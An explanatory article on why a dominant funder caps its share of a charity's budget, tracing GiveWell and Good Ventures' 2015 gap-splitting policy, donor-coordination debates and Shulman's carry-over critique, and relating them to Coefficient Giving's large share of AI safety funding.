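# Why a dominant funder declines to supply most of a charity's budget: the GiveWell and Good Ventures precedent and its effect on AI safety fundraising

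## What is a budget-share cap, and who are the funders involved?

A budget-share cap is a firm or loose limit on the fraction of an organisation's funding that one funder provides. A foundation with a cap of one half will supply at most half of a charity's money, even when its staff think the charity is excellent and the foundation could afford to fund all of it. The practice matters in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm, mainly because of Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It is the field's largest funder and has long been reluctant to supply more than about half of a grantee's money.

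In 2015, when Open Philanthropy was still a joint project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, a foundation, GiveWell advised Good Ventures to fund half of certain unmet needs at the charities on GiveWell's list and leave the other half to ordinary donors. Funding half of the unmet need is a different rule from funding half of the budget, and the two can produce very different grants for the same charity. They are easy to confuse because they sound similar and come from closely connected organisations.

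### GiveWell, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy

GiveWell researches charities and recommends a few to the public, mostly in global health. In 2015 its list included charities working on bed nets against malaria, deworming, and cash for very poor households. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of AI safety funders. GiveWell's audience includes many individuals who each give a modest sum, usually in December, and who cannot practically negotiate with one another or with a foundation.

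Good Ventures is the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, started in 2011. The name is also used to include the couple's personal wealth outside the foundation. According to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), that wealth then made up most of the money they meant to give away, and they wanted to give away the vast majority of it within their lifetimes. The same post said Good Ventures could give GiveWell's top charities anything from nothing to more than $100 million that year, while GiveWell expected all individual donors together to give tens of millions. A funder that can by itself supply most of the money available to an organisation or a field, as Good Ventures could, is a dominant funder.

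Open Philanthropy grew out of the collaboration between GiveWell and Good Ventures. It took its name in 2014 and worked on a much wider range of causes than GiveWell, including criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and the risks of advanced AI. Its leaders planned to finish separating it from GiveWell, with its own employees and accounts, by the end of 2016, but Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that they had missed that target. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

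For years, Open Philanthropy chose grants for Good Ventures to fund. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants, Tuna and Karnofsky approved them, and the money came from Tuna and Moskovitz. In *Update on Partnerships with External Donors*, Karnofsky (2018) wrote that Open Philanthropy was not a family foundation, because its mission was to do as much good as possible and not to serve any particular person's goals, but that its staff spent the vast majority of their time working with Tuna and Moskovitz. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the renamed organisation's communications director wrote that for most of its history it had operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". These descriptions are compatible, since the first is about the organisation's aim and the second about its practice. The practice matters more when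 working out what fraction of a charity's income comes from one source, because an Open Philanthropy grant and a Good Ventures grant were usually the same money.

The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 to signal that it now works with many donors. By then it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and had begun running pooled funds, including one against lead poisoning that raised over $125 million from a dozen partners. When it changed its name, it also turned every programme into a fund that outside donors can join. Tuna and Moskovitz are still its main source of money, according to Manifund.

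GiveWell and Coefficient are now legally and financially separate, but their boards overlap. Tuna chairs Coefficient and sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell, sits on Coefficient's board. Coefficient and Good Ventures have promised a total of $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for the three years from 2026, according to Reid (2026) in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

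### Funding gaps and general support

A funding gap, also called "room for more funding", is the money an organisation could use well in a given period, minus what it already has or expects to receive. GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* uses a three-year period and starts from the total that a charity says it could use productively. That total is partly a forecast of how fast the charity can hire and expand, and its projected income depends on guesses about other donors. Careful estimates of the same charity's gap could therefore differ, even if made at the same time.

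A general support grant is money that an organisation may spend on anything within its mission, including salaries, rent and unexpected needs. A project grant instead pays for one agreed piece of work. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, a general support grant of $25.6 million over three years. The question of one funder's share of the budget arises most naturally with general support, because the funder is paying for the whole organisation rather than a project with its own budget.

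Under splitting, a large funder commits in advance to a fixed share of an organisation's funding gap and gives exactly that amount, whatever other donors then do. GiveWell called this the funder's "fair share" in a 2015 post, and set it at 50 per cent for most of the opportunities the post covered. A budget-share cap instead limits how much of the organisation's whole income the funder will supply. It is only a ceiling, so a funder with a cap of one half may give a tenth of the budget, or nothing.

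### Half of the gap and half of the budget

Suppose a charity can make good use of $4 million next year and other donors have already given $3 million, leaving a funding gap of $1 million. A large funder that splits the gap in half gives $0.5 million, and the charity ends up with $3.5 million. A funder that caps its share at half the charity's budget can fill the entire gap, because $1 million is only a quarter of $4 million.

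Now suppose that other donors have given nothing, so the gap is the full $4 million. If the large funder fills half the gap, it gives $2 million and becomes the charity's only source of income. Under a strict cap of half the charity's money, it can give nothing, because any grant would be 100 per cent of that money.

If a charity can use *N* and others have given *R*, splitting the remaining gap in half produces a grant of (*N* − *R*)/2. A cap of half allows a grant of up to *R* or *N* − *R*, whichever is smaller, because a funder that provides no more than half of the total gives no more than everyone else combined.

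| Others have given | Funding gap | Grant under splitting | Funder's share of total | Largest grant under the cap | Funder's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4m | $2m | 100% | $0 | none |
| $1m | $3m | $1.5m | 60% | $1m | 50% |
| $2m | $2m | $1m | 33% | $2m | 50% |
| $3m | $1m | $0.5m | 14% | $1m | 25% |

Splitting gives a larger grant to a charity with few other supporters, but the cap permits a larger one once others have given more than about $1.33 million. The grant under splitting shrinks steadily as the charity's other income grows, while the grant permitted under the cap rises until the remaining gap becomes the tighter limit, then falls. A funder who says "we like to cover about half" could mean either rule, and a charity's fundraiser would want to know which.

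In the example, a splitting funder gives less because the charity already has the $3 million when the funder works out the gap. If the funder had committed first, when the gap was still $4 million, it would have promised $2 million and kept to that figure however much others later gave. The order of events therefore matters a good deal under splitting. Under a strict cap, the funder must know, or at least estimate, what others will give before it can say how much it may give.

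The top row of the table is also less artificial than it may look, because new organisations usually start there. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI and biosecurity work described helping to create missing organisations as part of the job. A cap applied strictly from the first day would rule out most of that work unless a second funder joined at the same time.

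A real cap also requires a decision about what counts as the budget. Support from Coefficient and Good Ventures for GiveWell's operations, for example, is capped at 20 per cent of its operating expenses. The $4.5 billion falls outside this cap because it is for the programmes GiveWell recommends. This distinction is not always visible from outside. Coefficient used to pay such grants directly to the recommended charities, but it will now give GiveWell $2 billion for malaria work, and GiveWell will make the grants. Coefficient's payments would therefore be far more than 20 per cent of all the money passing through GiveWell's accounts, even though the cap on operating support still held.

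A funder's share of a charity's budget also depends on the period measured. Karnofsky reported that one Open Philanthropy grant made up 54 per cent of the 2016 income of the Alliance for Safety and Justice, an American group working on sentencing reform. Coefficient's share of BlueDot's funding is harder to calculate. BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total, of which the general support grant would be about 36 per cent, but Coefficient has also given it money to take over a programme of career grants. The share could be higher or lower depending on which grants and years are counted.

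### One funder's weight in AI safety

Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in grants on the risks of advanced AI in 2016. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up institutions) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it expected to commit more than $1 billion by the end of the year, having committed $352 million in August alone.

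Coefficient provided roughly 72 per cent of the funding listed for 2025 in Manifund's table of funders, or $409 million of about $566 million. Manifund's figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it counts all the public grants of two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. With the lower figure, the share is still 69 per cent. Coefficient's share is expected to fall to 54 per cent in 2026, or $1 billion of about $1.85 billion, mainly because other large funders are arriving or growing. These figures are estimates, and some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another.

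The percentages may also understate how much depends on one couple. Moskovitz also gives through other channels. He is funding about $29 million of the $63 million in grants recommended in the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking process that previously relied on the investor Jaan Tallinn. The dependence extends to organisations that advise people about the field. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours' career guide for prospective grantmakers, discloses that Coefficient is both the largest funder in AI safety and the primary funder of 80,000 Hours.

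When one funder is this large, its cap can determine how big an organisation gets, or whether it opens at all, because there may be no one else who can supply the other half of the budget. The cap also limits how much the funder can give. If Coefficient had given no more than half the budget of each organisation it supported in 2025, its total giving to them could not have exceeded what they received from everyone else, and the other funders on Manifund's list gave only about $157 million.

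## How did GiveWell and Good Ventures come to split funding gaps with small donors?

GiveWell and Good Ventures took about two years to settle on splitting funding gaps with small donors. In late 2013, GiveWell (2013) was already uneasy about crowding out, where a large funder's gift leads others to give less. That winter Good Ventures tried to attract other donors by offering to match up to $5 million in gifts to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households. The match counted at most $100,000 from any one donor (*Our Giving Season Plans*, 2013). Donors gave enough to claim all of it.

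### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) used two imaginary donors to illustrate the underlying problem. A charity can use $X more, and Alice and Bob would each be willing to give all of it. If Alice finds out that Bob is going to fill the gap, she does best to spend her money elsewhere, and the same is true for Bob if Alice is going to fill it. Each therefore has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to give first.

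GiveWell's preferred solution was for Alice and Bob to tell each other the truth and give $X/2 each. If both expect to split the gap, neither loses anything by being honest. One reader, Michelle Hutchinson, thought they could do better by pooling what they know. If they also have similar values, one can fill the gap and the other can fund the next best option, and it makes no difference who does which. Her objection seems right for donors who agree on the next best option. The dilemma is serious when they don't, because each then wants the other to pay for the option they both like best.

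Good Ventures planned to give slightly more in 2014 than GiveWell expected from all individual donors combined, so by waiting until the end of December it could probably have brought every charity exactly to GiveWell's target. But then a person who gave $1,000 for bed nets would only have caused Good Ventures to give $1,000 less for bed nets and $1,000 more to another charity on GiveWell's list. Whichever charity they chose, individual donors would in effect have been supporting GiveWell's overall allocation, and they would have had a reason to wait for Good Ventures to give first.

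Good Ventures announced its grants before the giving season started, as it had the year before. Good Ventures (2014) listed $5 million for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets, $5 million for GiveDirectly, $3 million for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) and $250,000 for the Deworm the World Initiative, and said these were the full amounts it planned to give those charities for the next several months. GiveWell had considered its forecast of individual giving when recommending these amounts. A gift made that December could lower the following year's grant by changing the forecast. GiveWell thought this effect was too weak to matter much, because it predicted donors' behaviour badly and usually recommended round numbers.

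Good Ventures gave a different reason for leaving the gaps partly open, saying that the charities needed "a wide and sustainable base of donor support". This reason concerns the charities' health and would apply even if no donor behaved strategically. It is closer to the reasoning one would expect for a cap on a funder's share of a charity's budget than to the reasoning for splitting gaps with other donors.

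### The SCI compromise

GiveWell faced a real case like Bob's that same season. A donor privately told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, which helps governments run deworming programmes. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million. The donor relied on GiveWell's analysis but had slightly different values, and would have put the maximum at $8.3 million.

If GiveWell had fully used what the donor told it, it would have counted the $1 million towards its own target and asked its other followers for $1 million less. SCI, the donor's favourite charity, would have ended up with about $6.3 million, the same as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had instead kept quiet, GiveWell would have steered enough money to SCI to reach $6.3 million. The donor could then have added $1 million at the end of the season, for a total of $7.3 million, which is $1 million more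 than SCI would have received if the donor had been honest with GiveWell.

GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between those two outcomes. The midpoint between the two opinions about the maximum was $7.3 million, but that target would have given the donor everything they could have achieved by staying silent. GiveWell thought that ignoring the information would be unfair to the rest of its audience, and that exploiting it fully would antagonise the donor and discourage people from sharing their plans in future. The donor agreed that both sides had acted in good faith. In effect, each dollar from the donor raised SCI's total by 50 cents, and the other 50 cents freed up money for other charities.

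The midpoint was not obviously the right compromise. A reader, David Barry, suggested weighting the two outcomes by the money behind them. GiveWell was steering about $3.3 million to SCI and the donor was giving $1 million, so the target would have been about $6.53 million. Each of the donor's dollars would then have been worth about 23 cents to SCI. GiveWell's rule was simpler and gave donors the same return on each dollar, whatever the size of their gift.

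GiveWell soon offered the same terms to everyone. Under the policy in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II* (2014), any donor who thought a charity's maximum was too low could tell GiveWell the size of their gift. GiveWell would then raise the maximum by half that amount when it distributed money that other people had left to its discretion. It was reluctant to offset a gift just because it and the donor preferred different charities, but much less reluctant when the charity was running out of productive uses for money.

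One of five long-standing donors GiveWell consulted noted that all gifts eventually offset one another. If donors give a charity more than it can use this year, GiveWell will probably recommend less for it next year. Something like this had already happened to AMF, which received a large sum in 2011, struggled to arrange enough net distributions to spend it, and lost GiveWell's recommendation at the end of 2013 before regaining it in 2014.

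### Funging, matching and splitting

In 2014 the gaps were still fairly small. GiveDirectly could use about $40 million, while the other top charities needed about $18 million between them, and GiveWell expected its followers to cover the most critical needs. A year later, GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) put the gaps at $98.2 million for AMF, $84 million for GiveDirectly, $26.3 million for SCI and $19 million for Deworm the World, a total of roughly $228 million. Good Ventures could have covered a large part of this itself, so besides announcing its grants early, it now had to decide how much to leave for other donors.

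If Good Ventures had filled every gap, GiveWell would have had no reason to keep recommending these charities to the public. In a November 2015 post on giving now or later, GiveWell estimated that the charities could then lose tens of millions of dollars from individuals in the short run, and more in the long run because it expected individual giving to grow. It also worried that if Good Ventures became known for filling every good gap it found, other donors would have a reason to avoid the causes it cared about, and those causes could end up with much less money overall. GiveWell considered three ways for Good Ventures to give a lot without driving other donors away.

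Under the first approach, which GiveWell called "funging" (from "fungible"), Good Ventures would wait until about February 2016, see what individuals had given, and fill whatever gaps remained. Every charity would get all it could use, and Good Ventures would spend no more than necessary. But an individual's gift would only reduce Good Ventures' grant. GiveWell doubted that most donors would notice, but it still objected because it did not want its recommendations to appeal only to people who had misunderstood them. It also thought that less obvious versions would have the same flaw, since any policy that guarantees that a gap will be filled makes individual gifts redundant.

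Under matching, Good Ventures would give a dollar for each dollar that GiveWell tracked from individuals, so a small donor's gift would count double. But individuals would then decide how much Good Ventures gave and where, so it could give far too little, far too much, or to the wrong charities. Matching programmes are also troublesome to run.

Splitting was a middle option between the other two approaches. With Good Ventures' share fixed in advance, individuals would have no added incentive or disincentive to give, provided that GiveWell set the share on principle rather than by forecasting their donations. Good Ventures could still concentrate on the most valuable gaps. The drawback was that some good opportunities might go unfunded if individuals didn't provide the rest.

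Suppose that a charity has a gap of $10 million, and compare what happens when individuals give $2 million with what happens when they give $3 million:

| Approach | Total if individuals give $2m | Total if individuals give $3m | Effect of the extra $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | $10m (Good Ventures gives $8m) | $10m (Good Ventures gives $7m) | none |
| Matching, dollar for dollar | $4m (Good Ventures gives $2m) | $6m (Good Ventures gives $3m) | $2m |
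| Splitting, half each | $7m (Good Ventures gives $5m) | $8m (Good Ventures gives $5m) | $1m |

Funging raises the most for the charity in both columns, so a donor who cares only about this year's total would favour it. Jamie Cassidy, a reader, argued in the comments on GiveWell's 2015 recommendations that GiveWell was greatly overestimating the harm from funging. At worst, he wrote, his gift would amount to giving money to Good Ventures, and that needn't discourage anyone who trusted Good Ventures to use it well. He called it a terrible waste to leave excellent opportunities unfunded when Good Ventures could afford them.

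Karnofsky replied that many donors did not want to support everything Good Ventures did. Some of its other grants were controversial, while people gave to GiveWell's top charities because the case for them was concrete and could be checked. He agreed that most individuals would probably prefer funging, but said it would let them stop giving with no consequences for the charities, when part of GiveWell's aim was to get them to help. He also denied that the unspent money was wasted, because Good Ventures would spend it later on the best opportunities it could find. He was so unsure how those would compare with the present ones that he thought little value was lost for each dollar held back.

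Cassidy accepted that the critical question was whether money saved for later would do nearly as much good as money spent now, since otherwise splitting would sacrifice a lot of good. He suspected that it would do less good, because he expected many more donors to be competing for the best opportunities in future, but he didn't hold this view firmly.

### The formula of 2015

GiveWell first broke each charity's needs into separate gaps and ranked them, instead of applying a flat 50 per cent to everything. It reasoned that the first million dollars given to a charity can do much more good than the twentieth. "Capacity-relevant" gaps were for money that would help a charity develop, for example by entering a new country and showing it could work there. "Incentive" gaps were for guaranteeing each top charity at least $1 million, to encourage other charities to try to qualify. "Execution" gaps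 were for more of a charity's existing work, and GiveWell divided them into three levels by how likely the charity was to need the money in the coming year.

GiveWell then defined two totals. *X* was the sum of the must-fund gaps, which that year were the capacity-relevant and incentive gaps. *Y* was the sum of all the gaps that were significantly better than simply handing cash to very poor people and also an excellent fit for individual donors. *Y* included *X*. The recommended total for Good Ventures was

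max(*X*, *Y*/2),

that is, all of the must-fund gaps or half of the wider pool, whichever was greater.

*X* was $24.9 million, made up of capacity-relevant gaps of $7.6 million at Deworm the World, $6.5 million at AMF and $8.8 million at GiveDirectly, plus $1 million each for GiveDirectly and SCI as an incentive. *Y* was about $88.8 million, the sum of the first eight gaps in GiveWell's ranking ($76.8 million) and half of the ninth ($24 million in full). GiveWell recommended half of *Y*, $44.4 million, because it was more than *X*. It would have reduced this amount if necessary to keep Good Ventures' giving for the year, including an allowance for possible exit grants when it stopped supporting an organisation, to no more than 5 per cent of the available capital, but no reduction was needed.

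The size of the grant depended a good deal on which funding gaps GiveWell counted in *Y*. Counting all of the ninth gap would have added $6 million to the grant. The $44.4 million was half of *Y* but only about a fifth of the $228 million the charities could have used in total, because most of the lower-ranked gaps were outside *Y*.

The formula also didn't match GiveWell's description of it. In the post's summary, Good Ventures would pay for 100 per cent of the must-fund gaps and 50 per cent of the opportunities that were above the benchmark but not must-fund. Cassidy pointed out that this would naturally give *X* + (*Y* − *X*)/2, or $56.85 million, and another reader, Martin Randall, had understood the recommendation the same way. Under the actual formula, Good Ventures had $19.5 million left after covering the $24.9 million of must-fund gaps, enough for about 31 per cent of the other $63.9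 million in the pool.

Karnofsky defended the formula by arguing that the must-fund gaps were part of the pool, half of which individuals should cover in the long run. If only the other gaps were split, Good Ventures would pay for a larger share of the pool whenever more of it was must-fund, which could leave too little for individuals in some years. His version is coherent, but it means that the 50 per cent was a share of the whole pool, not of the opportunities GiveWell was willing to see go unfunded.

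GiveWell admitted that it was hard to say what the right long-term split was. It chose 50 per cent, a round number rather than a calculated one, largely because it did not want to base the split, or seem to base it, on how much individuals were likely to give. Doing so would have let expected donations from individuals displace Good Ventures' own. GiveWell also thought half was a reasonable share for a single "anchor" donor with great resources and strong conviction, with everybody else supplying the rest.

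GiveWell estimated that other donors would give the top charities about $15 million between late November and the end of January, roughly a third of the $44.4 million left for them to fill. If that forecast was right, about $29 million would still have been unfilled at the end of January. If GiveWell had set Good Ventures' share by subtracting the forecast from *Y*, it would have recommended about $74 million.

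### How the charities shared the money

With the total fixed, GiveWell could have had Good Ventures cover half of each charity's gaps below the must-fund line, which would have left each charity with plenty of room for individual donations. It chose instead to go down the ranking and fill the gaps in order until the money ran out, so that the most valuable needs came first. Where gaps were tied, Good Ventures gave each the same number of dollars until it had filled one of them, and then carried on with the others. GiveWell thought that the two methods would have produced fairly similar results that year. Even so, the shares for individual charities were nowhere near half:

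| Charity | Gaps counted in *Y* | Recommended grant | Share of those gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | $62.3m | $22.8m | 37% |
| Deworm the World | $10.8m | $10.8m | 100% |
| GiveDirectly | $9.8m | $9.8m | 100% |
| SCI | $5.9m | $1.0m | 17% |
| All four | $88.8m | $44.4m | 50% |

The split therefore held across the four charities combined, but not for any one of them. GiveWell also did not limit Good Ventures' share of any charity's total income. It advised individuals to give to AMF because AMF had the most valuable gap still open. AMF needed about $27.5 million more to have a better-than-even chance of not being held back by lack of money.

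GiveWell also noted an exception, writing that other donors' incentives are less important for opportunities that have "no other logical supporters". Bed nets and deworming had tens of thousands of potential supporters, but a new organisation in an obscure field may have almost none, in which case a large funder could pay for everything and discourage hardly anyone.

### An economist's view

GiveWell described its approach as far from fully satisfying and sought outside advice. In May 2016 Karnofsky spoke to S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), Ali had not come across splitting before but thought it defensible. It needs no negotiation with individual donors and avoids the disincentive of funging. It also lets GiveWell move first and others respond, instead of everyone having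 to guess at once, and gives individuals a tangible amount to aim for. Ali was less favorable toward matching, partly because Good Ventures might not share the preferences of the donors it would be following.

Ali had little theory to offer in support. He said that much of the research on giving starts from what fundraisers do in practice, which is mostly matching. Economists who design rules for groups usually worry about people's private information and assume that the designer can tell everyone how to behave, as long as complying is in their interest. When economists study people who can't coordinate, they usually take the rules of the game as given. Ali later wrote that he knew of no work on GiveWell's particular problem, and that studying it might be useful.

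The nearest thing he could suggest was the "1/*n* rule", under which each of *n* people who can't communicate takes on 1/*n* of a shared task. If everyone follows the rule, together they do the whole task and no more. The rule fits Alice and Bob, with *n* equal to two, but it fits Good Ventures only if thousands of small donors count as one person, and nothing in the rule justifies counting them that way.

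Ali thought GiveWell was right to worry about funging, but he expected the damage to come slowly, because people might take a couple of years to realise that their donations made no difference. He compared this with laboratory experiments, including ones in which people contribute to a common pot, where players who face new incentives move gradually towards what theory predicts. If so, one good year under a funging policy would be poor evidence that the policy was safe. Michael Dickens, a reader of the November 2015 post, had suggested trying different approaches in different years to see how donors responded, and Karnofsky had answered that one or two years of giving data wouldn't settle a concern about long-term behaviour.

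The conversation also covered a hybrid in which Good Ventures would first give 50 per cent of each gap, wait to see what individuals gave, and then fill part of the remainder. GiveWell could publish the rule for the second contribution in advance, in keeping with its commitment to transparency. The notes include two versions of that contribution, which affect small donors quite differently.

In one version, Good Ventures fills half of the gap that remains after its own half share and individuals' gifts. For a charity with a $10 million gap and individual gifts of *d* million dollars, the total is 5 + *d* + (5 − *d*)/2, or 7.5 + *d*/2. Each dollar from an individual therefore adds 50 cents, the same rate as in the SCI compromise. In the other version, Good Ventures gives enough to bring the charity to at least 80 per cent of what it needs, which is $8 million in this example. Individual gifts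 then add nothing to the total until together they exceed $3 million, after which each extra dollar adds a full dollar. Small donors would have to guess whether others would give enough to pass that threshold. When individuals give little, both versions leave less of the gap open than pure splitting does, by offsetting some of what individuals give.

### From a share of the gap to a budget

Good Ventures used the 2015 formula only once. In November 2016, when the list had three more charities and even more room for funding, GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2016* (2016) put Good Ventures' expected contribution at a fixed $50 million. Good Ventures would still fill the highest-ranked gaps first, but the size of the gaps no longer determined the total. GiveWell expected about $27 million from other donors by the following June and predicted that some high-value opportunities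 would go unfunded.

The main reason for the change was a higher estimate of how much Good Ventures could achieve by giving later. In 2015, GiveWell had assumed that the last dollar Good Ventures ever gave away would do about as much good as a cash transfer to a very poor person, which made the better top charities look like good value by comparison. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) guessed that the last dollar would do more good than a gift to the top charities. He illustrated this with four possibilities, among them a large need for money to reduce the risks of advanced AI or of pandemics. He gave each an independent 10 per cent chance of providing uses for billions of dollars that would do five times as much good as the top charities. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. Even if a saved dollar achieves nothing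 in the other cases, its expected value is therefore about 5 × 0.34 = 1.7 times that of a dollar given to the top charities.

Taken alone, that argument supported giving the top charities as little as possible. But Karnofsky stressed that his guess was tentative and unstable, and he didn't want to cut their funding sharply one year and perhaps restore it the next. He also felt that someone giving away billions ought to give a significant amount to proven ways of helping poor people. He settled on $50 million because it was close to what Good Ventures had given at the end of 2015.

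Splitting remained Karnofsky's default for "the most challenging coordination issues", but it was no longer relevant to deciding how much the top charities should get. This was probably because a budget set on other grounds, and well below the total need, already achieved the aims of splitting: it left plenty for individuals to fund and did not shrink when they gave more. Partly because GiveWell's policy had attracted so much criticism, he had spent nearly all of the hours set aside for that year's top-charity decision on coordination between donors. He regretted this, and now thought the value of the last dollar was the more important question.

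Since then, Good Ventures has not set its giving to GiveWell's recommendations as a fixed share of the gaps. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explained the amount mainly as an attempt to make the last grant funded through GiveWell about as cost-effective as the last one funded elsewhere in Coefficient's global health work. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) used the same reasoning for a much larger sum. Other donors' gifts can still affect the amount, because GiveWell's best unfunded grants are more likely to meet Coefficient's standard when those donors have given less.

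## Did splitting keep small gifts from being offset, and was half a fair share?

GiveWell chose splitting in 2015 partly to avoid "any reality or appearance of 'funging'". Because Good Ventures fixed its share in advance, a small gift would not change what it paid. In August 2016 Carl Shulman, a researcher who did some consulting for GiveWell on Open Philanthropy's work, objected that this holds within a single giving season but can fail over several. A need that nobody pays for this year often becomes part of next year's gap, and a funder that splits that gap too will pay for some of it.

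### Gaps that carry over

If a donor gives $100 to a charity whose unfilled needs all last until someone pays for them, the charity's gap the following year is $100 smaller than it would have been. A funder that fills half the gap each year therefore gives $50 less. The remaining $50 difference halves again each year, so the funder has offset 75 per cent of the gift after two years and 87.5 per cent after three. By then the gift has added only $12.50 to the charity's total funding.

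Shulman used an extreme case to show that splitting repeatedly is effectively funging. A charity has a gap of $1 billion on 1 December, and on each of the month's 31 days a large donor fills half of whatever remains. If no one else gives, the large donor fills all but 47 cents of the gap. A small gift made with *n* days left adds only 1/2ⁿ of its value to the final total.

Yearly splitting is slower but can have the same result. In another of Shulman's examples, a charity finds $100 million of new needs every year, each need lasts until the following year's giving, and the charity pays for the oldest needs first. If nobody else gives, a funder that fills half the gap gives $50 million in the first year. In the second year, the remaining $50 million joins the new $100 million, and the funder gives $75 million. Its grants rise towards $100 million a year, at which point it pays for every need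 in full, a year late, even though it never fills more than half of any year's gap.

Most needs probably neither last forever nor expire on a known date. Let *d* be the fraction of the unfilled gap that disappears each year, and *s* the share of the gap that the funder fills. A small donor gives $1 after the funder has committed its money for the year. Without that dollar, a need worth *d* would have lapsed before the next grant, so this part of the gift is a lasting addition. The other 1 − *d* would have carried over, and the funder would have paid for a share *s* of it. That leaves (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*), of which a fraction *d* lapses the year after, and so on. The lasting effect of the dollar is therefore

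*d* + *d*(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) + *d*(1 − *d*)²(1 − *s*)² + … = *d* / (1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)).

The formula gives the chance that a need lapses before the large funder pays for it. The gift keeps its full value if no needs carry over (*d* = 1), while the funder eventually offsets all of it if they all do (*d* = 0). Shulman's results for a $100 gift and a funder that fills half the gap match the formula. The right-hand column applies it to a funder that fills 80 per cent.

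| Unfilled gap that disappears each year | Lasting effect of $100, funder fills 50% | Lasting effect of $100, funder fills 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18.18 | $12.20 |
| 25% | $40.00 | $29.41 |
| 50% | $66.67 | $55.56 |

With a half share, a gift keeps more than half of its value only if more than a third of the unfilled gap disappears each year. Nobody seems to have measured this fraction, *d*, for GiveWell's charities. Shulman, an outsider, thought some of them probably had gaps that carried over. GiveDirectly is the clearest example, since there will still be poor households to give cash to next year. He didn't think offsetting was a problem for charity in general, because many charities rely on small, habitual gifts from people who don't adjust their giving in response to other donors.

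These figures leave out that the charity gets the money sooner and that the funder spends what it saves on something else, both of which make offsetting less bad for a donor. *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* argues that small donors can roughly match a large funder's cost-effectiveness by giving to charities it would otherwise have funded. That should satisfy donors who trust the funder's other choices, but it does little for those who gave to bed nets because they did not want to pay for Good Ventures' other grants. Karnofsky had said these were the donors he was trying to protect.

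### What could have been done about carry-over

Shulman's simplest remedy was for the funder to fill half of the *new* gap each year, or to subtract past unmet gaps before calculating its share. A small gift would then not affect later grants. But the funder would have to leave old needs unfunded even when they were among the best things it could pay for.

He also suggested estimating the offset and cancelling it, for example with a match. Suppose a quarter of the unfilled gap lapses each year, so that $40 of a $100 gift lasts. If the funder adds $150 at once, the charity gets $250, of which $100 lasts. The funder then gives $150 less in later years, so it is only paying early. It would be hard to guess how fast needs lapse, and at 10 per cent a year the match would have to be $450.

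Another possibility was for Good Ventures to fully fund the gaps at charities like AMF and leave GiveWell's followers to fund GiveDirectly, or some future charity that could absorb enormous sums. A reader named Avi objected that this might discourage people who preferred AMF to GiveDirectly. Shulman replied that he was describing an option, not recommending it. He guessed that Good Ventures' last dollar had a good chance of doing more good than a dollar given to AMF. He wanted GiveWell to account for carry-over whatever it did next, because it had already assured donors that their gifts would not be offset.

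Another reader, Ryan, pointed out that a gift can also widen the next year's gap, because a very young organisation that raises more in its first year may grow faster and need more in its second. At a 25 per cent lapse rate, a $100 gift takes $75 off the following year's gap, but if it also helps the charity grow enough to use another $100, the gap rises by a net $25 and the splitting funder gives $12.50 more. Shulman agreed and said he had thought of growth as one influence on the rate of decay. He added that growth at the top charities could plausibly outpace the return on invested money. Shulman's objection is therefore weakest for new organisations and strongest for large charities doing more of the same work.

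Good Ventures switched to its fixed $50 million three months after Shulman wrote, and never split the top charities' gaps a second time. An earlier gift to AMF could still have moved some of that money to a charity lower in GiveWell's ranking, but it could not shrink the total. Shulman was right about the policy as GiveWell had described it, but the policy changed before the compounding losses in his examples could occur.

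### Ben Hoffman's case against partial funding

Ben Hoffman, who had worked with GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, had nearly the opposite complaint. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* (2017), he asked why a foundation with about $10 billion to give away was leaving excellent charities short of money. He accepted Shulman's point about carry-over but was not much worried about offsetting. In the longer series behind that post, *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, he argued that donors who find a gap already filled will usually do something nearly as good with their money, since they were already looking for the same sort of thing.

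GiveWell estimated at the time, with much uncertainty, that AMF saved a child's life for about $3,500. If Good Ventures had filled AMF's funding gap, nobody else could have saved a life at that price by giving to AMF. Leaving part of the gap open kept the estimate true for other donors, but Hoffman pointed out that it also meant more children would die of malaria, and he thought GiveWell needed a strong reason to accept that.

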